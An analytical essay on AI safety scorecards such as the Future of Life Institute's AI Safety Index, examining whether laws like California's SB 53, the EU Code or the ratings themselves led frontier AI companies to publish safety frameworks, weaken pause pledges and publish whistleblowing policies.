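Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen, but that would not easily explain its F grades in four other domains. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

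The Seoul pledge gives a fairer comparison because Mistral, Meta and xAI all made it. By June 2025, Meta and xAI had each published a framework or a draft of one, but Mistral still had not a year later. This difference suggests that something about the companies mattered. Mistral's leaders may have cared less about the risks, or the company may have had fewer staff to write a framework. Comparing Mistral with a similarly small developer that sells in Europe but has its headquarters elsewhere would help separate the effects of size and location.

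### Frameworks published near legal deadlines

The Institute says that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had an effect. The dates it gives support this account for only three of the companies. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, so neither company had changed its document since the previous edition. OpenAI's framework was more than a year old in June 2026, so if it complied with SB 53, the company met the Californian deadline without revising it.

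Anthropic issued its revision on 24 February 2026, Meta on 7 April and Google DeepMind on 17 April. All three came after SB 53 took effect and before European enforcement began, so the companies could have been responding to either deadline, or to neither. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published 13 days before SB 53 took effect, is the only document that both its date and its stated purpose link to the Californian law.

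The wording of the frameworks is more informative than their dates. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's April framework says the company is developing ways for employees to report "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections use nearly the same phrase. Meta's framework also provides for reports on internal use, which SB 53 also covers, and adds loss of control to its main risks. For the earlier version, METR had listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

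The shared phrase makes it likely that Meta's drafters consulted SB 53. The phrase is much better evidence of the law's influence than Meta's rise from a D+ to a C-. But the law may not have influenced the whole document, because Meta's new leaders could have wanted a broader framework anyway and used the law's language where it was convenient.

Google DeepMind's case is weaker evidence that laws drove the change. In July 2026, the Institute listed the addition of manipulation and misalignment to the company's framework as progress. But METR's December 2025 survey lists both among the risks in version 3.0, so Google DeepMind added them before SB 53 took effect. European rules may still have contributed to the addition of manipulation, which the EU Code requires signatories to consider.

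### The weakening of pause pledges

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. The pledge also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It did not depend on what other companies were doing.

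Anthropic has revised the policy often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026, and the changelog in the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a ninth, dated 8 July. The version of 24 February 2026 changed the pledge. In that version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

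Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a similar explanation from an executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic also writes that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company changed its pledge before it had to give anything up to keep it.

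Some of the old restraint remains in a different form. In April, Anthropic clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Under version 3.2, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed if comparisons with competitors' risks play a major role in it. Neither provision commits Anthropic to pausing.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases if overall risk doesn't increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those developers'. In its earlier framework, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. Reviewers found that Meta had since backslid on this commitment and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its own.

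As late as December 2025, METR counted both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the eight with conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether a policy had such conditions, while the reviewers judged how firm the conditions were, so the two accounts of OpenAI can both be right.

No law required any of these companies to promise a pause. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't specify which results should stop a release.

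The EU Code goes further because its signatories promise to make decisions about development, release and use according to whether the risks are acceptable. A signatory that found its risks unacceptable would have to stop or change its plans, so the promise partly overlaps with a pause pledge. But each company sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk, and Meta hasn't signed.

SB 53 may have briefly made some existing pledges binding, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If Meta and Google DeepMind used their 2025 frameworks to comply, they could have faced a penalty for breaking a pause condition from 1 January until they revised the documents in April. Anthropic had named a separate document as its compliance framework, so its pledge was probably never covered.

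There is little evidence that SB 53 encouraged companies to weaken their pledges, even though three of the four revisions came in the first four months in which a broken promise could bring a fine. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, before SB 53 had passed. Breaking Anthropic's pledge probably carried no legal penalty, and the company cited competition as its reason for the revision. The maximum fine of $1 million would also be small compared with the cost of pausing a frontier model.

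According to the Institute's summary, under its compliance framework Anthropic assesses remaining risk by the scale, probability and consequences of harm. Its voluntary policy, which Anthropic is freer to change, also lets the company consider how its risks compare with competitors'. This is only weak evidence that legal duties preserve a standard better than pledges do, because the summary may leave out relevant passages.

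The scores barely reflect these changes. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B-. The panel praised Anthropic's detailed thresholds, outside reviews and named risk officer, which may have outweighed the weaker pledge. OpenAI's grade was the same in the last two editions because the document reviewers graded in 2025 already included the company's change.

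The index's design contributes to this. In the first edition, "Conditional pauses" was a separate indicator in the Safety Frameworks domain. The Institute then adopted SaferAI's four broad indicators, which treat pausing as one part of a larger assessment. A reader who wanted to follow the pledges over time would have to read the frameworks.

### What breaks the time series

Changes in the index itself make its scores hard to compare across editions.

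| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers kept from the previous panel | – | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Only four reviewers (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) have served on all four panels. Recalculating the scores from their grades alone would be the simplest way to remove the effect of changes in panel membership, but nobody outside the Institute can do this because it keeps individual grades confidential.

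The last two editions are the easiest pair to compare because they share 35 indicators. One of the two indicators added in the latest edition covers military use. The first edition also had an indicator on military use, but the Institute dropped it for the next two. A company could therefore have gained or lost points between 2024 and 2026 as the indicator disappeared and came back, even if its military work didn't change.

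Indicators also move between domains. Lobbying counted towards governance in July 2025 and towards Information Sharing from December. When it moved, Anthropic's governance grade fell from an A- to a B- and OpenAI's rose from a C- to a C+. Reviewers had a better opinion of Anthropic's record on legislation than of OpenAI's, so the move may explain part of both changes, even if neither company changed how it was governed.

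The models also change. In 2024, reviewers considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Llama 3.1, whose successors have different abilities and test results. A better benchmark score may come from a new training method unrelated to a company's safety policy. The Future of Life Institute also changed how it used SaferAI's work for Safety Frameworks. It relied on SaferAI's analysis in July 2025 but took only its indicators and evidence in 2026.

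SaferAI also changed its rating method, narrowing its evidence to frameworks alone. A company's score could fall with that change even if its framework had improved. The later ratings are more comparable with each other, but they don't cover the period before the change.

### The missing baseline

Regular scoring also began too late to record how the main practices started. Anthropic published its first safety framework on 19 September 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index followed in October, and the three safety scorecards all date from 2024. By the time the Future of Life Institute published its first grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks, and their safety research had begun even earlier.

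The index therefore has no score for those three companies from before they adopted a framework, so it can't show whether adopting one changed how they tested or protected their models. Meta and xAI are the exceptions, because they had no frameworks in the first edition but had them by the next. Even for these two, the index shows when they adopted the practice but not who invented it. By then they had several published examples to copy.

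The late start matters even more for judging the effect of laws. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If legislators built on an existing practice, the scores just before a law took effect already included that practice, and comparing them with later scores would miss the companies' earlier contribution. The comparison would also miss any influence governments had on the first frameworks through requests, summits or the prospect of regulation.

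Raters could reconstruct part of the baseline by scoring old documents. They could apply SaferAI's criteria to Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's beta framework, which both still exist. Practices inside the companies are harder to recover, since many tests and safeguards from before 2023 left no public record. Even a complete set of old scores would show only when each practice appeared. Identifying who originated it would require drafts, correspondence and accounts from people who were there.

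## Do the scorecards themselves change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly to change what they do. It wants the AI Safety Index to offset commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the December 2025 edition, presents the index's recommendations as ways to improve companies' practices "and their resulting scores". If the pressure works, the index causes some of the practices it records, and part of the credit for them belongs to civil society.

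### Ratings in other industries

Researchers have studied the effects of ratings for longer in other industries. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) looked at environmental ratings that guide investors towards responsible companies. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or promised large benefits. According to a literature review, *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024), firms with poor first ratings did later improve more than firms with good ones. The ratings may not have caused this, since a firm first rated in an unusually bad year will tend to look better later whether or not the rating affects it.

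Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied environmental ratings by KLD, a research firm for socially responsible investors. They found that unrated manufacturers also changed their behaviour on toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Comparing graded and ungraded AI developers could therefore understate a scorecard's effect. The result also suggests that ratings may work best where a regulator could act on the same problem, which would make it hard to separate their effects.

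A good rating can even lead a company to do less of what earned it the rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes companies that gave less after a rater classed them as generous. The researchers suspect that managers worried about extra scrutiny and about appearing to neglect shareholders. An AI company with a high safety grade might react similarly if its investors saw safety mainly as a cost.

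Companies care about ESG ratings in large part because of investors. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite one study in which downgrades cut share prices by 1.08% within a month, and another in which a change to companies' scores raised the interest margins on their loans by about 10%. A nonprofit's safety grade may not have financial consequences like these, so the ESG results may overstate what AI scorecards can do.

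### Better practice or better paperwork?

A company can raise its score by improving its practices or by improving only what the rater measures. Kiesel and Schnitzler could partly separate the two because Refinitiv, a leading ESG rater, changed its method in April 2020, cutting the score for an undisclosed item from half the maximum to zero. Before and after the change, they downloaded scores for the same companies and years, so they could measure how much the new method alone changed each company's score. The average loss was 7.8 points out of 100, and 86% of firms lost points.

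They then followed 6,149 firms, using data from 2018 to 2023. The firms that lost most from the new method later improved most, and their scores also rose at another rater, S&P Global. Among firms that lost more than ten points, the share publishing sustainability reports rose from 40% to over 80% within two years. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. However, these trends had started before Refinitiv changed its method, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the change caused them.

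The firms that later reduced their carbon emissions relative to their size, however, tended to be heavy emitters that already reported well and had gained from the new method. Firms that had only just started reporting may cut emissions later, since operations take longer to change than paperwork. But Kiesel and Schnitzler also review interviews at 18 Italian firms, which suggest that companies respond to ratings mainly by disclosing more.

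Law schools provide a more blatant example. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed people at American law schools about the *U.S. News* rankings for research that includes a 2007 paper. Schools broke the ranking down into its parts and set target test scores and grades for the students they admitted. Many also spent heavily on promotional material sent only to administrators at other schools, whose opinions count towards the ranking. Sauder told the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013) that schools often "respond to the numbers rather than the phenomena that they're supposed to represent".

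Costs help explain why. Suppose a company's score depends on its practices *p* and its disclosures *d*:

*s* = *αp* + *βd*

If one more unit of practice costs *c*(p) and one more unit of disclosure costs *c*(d), a company that wants only a higher score will spend on disclosure first whenever

*β* ÷ *c*(d) > *α* ÷ *c*(p).

If a new safeguard costs $5 million and earns two points, while publishing an existing policy costs $50,000 and earns one, publishing earns 50 times as many points per dollar. Raters can reduce this incentive by giving safety practices more weight, but only if they can observe them.

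### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The table lists the policy alongside events that might explain it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous reporting line for staff |
| 4 June 2024 | AI company insiders call for whistleblower protection, after a row over OpenAI's exit agreements |
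| July 2024 | Complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements makes headlines |
| 1 August 2024 | A US senator questions OpenAI about the agreements |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections |
| **October 2024** | **OpenAI publishes its policy** |
| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index |
| January 2025 | Introduction of the bill that became SB 53 |
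| July 2025 | Second index and the Publish Your Policies campaign both ask other companies to publish |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Third index; Anthropic publishes a partial policy |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53's whistleblower protections take effect |
| **12 January 2026** | **OpenAI revises its policy** |

OpenAI cannot have been responding to the index's grades, the Publish Your Policies campaign or SB 53 itself, because all of them came later. It might have known that an index was in preparation, but it refused to answer the first survey, which would be odd for a company trying to earn a better grade. SaferAI's first ratings also date from October 2024, but they did not yet cover governance. AI Lab Watch is harder to rule out, because Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024 and its first version gave points for whistleblower policies.

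The row over OpenAI's agreements with its staff is a much more likely trigger for the publication of its whistleblowing policy. By early June, chief executive Sam Altman had retreated from a policy that threatened the stock options of departing employees who didn't cooperate, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July, the press reported insiders' concerns that staff seemed to need permission before going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop reports to regulators. The Future of Life Institute takes no credit for the whistleblowing policy, writing that OpenAI published it "only after media reports".

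The wording of the policy supports this account. In the published version, OpenAI (2024) states that it does not prohibit staff from reporting concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or other agencies, which was the point in dispute.

But OpenAI also faced pressure from whistleblowers, who had complained to the SEC that the agreements were illegal, and from Senator Grassley (2024), who told Altman that they might be stifling legally protected disclosures. OpenAI may have been responding to journalists, its own employees, a senator or a regulator. It may also have expected California to try again after the veto of SB 1047. The company could also have acted on its own initiative, since OpenAI (2026) says that it introduced the anonymous line in April 2024, before the July headlines.

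SB 53 is a more likely cause of the January 2026 revision, which came 11 days after the law took effect. In the new text, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they can report violations of SB 53 to California's Attorney General. It also creates a separate route for raising AI safety concerns that may not involve a rule violation, such as gaps in testing before a launch. OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and will normally provide an update within 30 days.

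Either the index or the law could have prompted those deadlines. In late 2025, OpenAI said its policy had none, in survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The survey described a "standard" policy as acknowledgement within seven days and updates within 30, which gave OpenAI a template. SB 53 requires monthly updates on certain reports, though the match is imperfect because OpenAI's 30-day deadline doesn't cover every safety concern. Still, the reference to the Attorney General points to the law, since a company writing only for a scorecard would have little reason to include it.

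OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received AIWI's assessment. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggests that competition may have played a part, presenting the revision as a move against Anthropic, which had published its own policy weeks earlier.

### Recommendations that companies followed

The July 2025 index allows a more direct test, because the Institute listed steps that could raise each company's future scores "with relatively modest effort". It told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. The Publish Your Policies campaign asked for the same thing that month, and a press release from the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025) cited the index in support. AIWI, which runs the campaign, later helped the Institute with its research on whistleblowing policies.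 The index and the campaign overlap too much to count as independent sources of pressure.

Anthropic came closest to following the advice. In the next survey it wrote, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future", and by 18 December it had published a policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the document covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas the index's advice was for a full whistleblowing policy.

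AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that Anthropic seemed to have acted without direct pressure from regulators and without a scandal. That is fair insofar as SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. But SB 53 was two weeks from taking effect, and Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) mentions the law's whistleblower protections with approval. The survey answer shows that Anthropic told the Institute about its plans, but not that the Institute prompted them. The index, the campaign, the approaching law, OpenAI's example and Anthropic's own preference all remain possible causes.

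xAI also did some of what the index recommended. The Institute advised it to strengthen its draft safety framework and to publish the results of its safety tests with new models. xAI released a final framework in August 2025, a month later, and published test results for Grok 4.1 in November. However, it had already promised a framework and written a draft, so the index may have affected the timing at most.

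In its late 2025 survey response, Google selected the option for a public whistleblowing policy and linked to its code of conduct, implying that it already met the recommendation on whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) nevertheless records that Google DeepMind has no public-facing policy.

### Recommendations that companies ignored

Much of the Future of Life Institute's advice from July 2025 had no visible effect. The Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies by June 2026, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not followed its recommendation to publish theirs. Z.ai and DeepSeek still had not published safety frameworks, although the Institute had asked both to. It had also urged all seven companies in the 2025 edition to publish a first plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the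 human-level AI they hope to build. A year later, its reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies.

Some companies responded by withdrawing or resisting. xAI stopped answering the index's survey, and Koch told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

These results do not fit well with the environmental research, in which firms with poor first ratings improved most. Anthropic, which already had the highest grade, came closest to publishing the policy that the index asked for, while Z.ai and DeepSeek, which both had failing grades, did not publish frameworks. Seven companies are too few to show that AI developers respond differently in general, but they show that a failing grade is not enough to make a company act.

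Ease isn't enough either, since publishing an existing policy should take little effort. One possible reason for refusing is that publication would expose faults. *Call on AI companies*, a post launching the campaign, claims there is good reason to believe several companies' internal policies violate the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. If that is right, publishing could create a legal problem far worse for a company than a low grade.

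Direct evidence that a grade has changed an AI company's safeguards is therefore thin. For Anthropic and xAI, the evidence is the timing of their changes, and both companies had other reasons to act. Effects on disclosure are better documented. For example, Wan and colleagues reported that their transparency index had led some companies to reveal more. SaferAI clearly influenced G42's safety framework, but by helping to write it, not by scoring the company.

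The Future of Life Institute could gather better evidence with little effort by adding questions to its survey. It could ask each company which practices it has changed since the previous edition, when it decided to change them, and whether it has documents from that time recording why. Companies might credit the index to flatter the Institute, so the documents would be stronger evidence than the answers.
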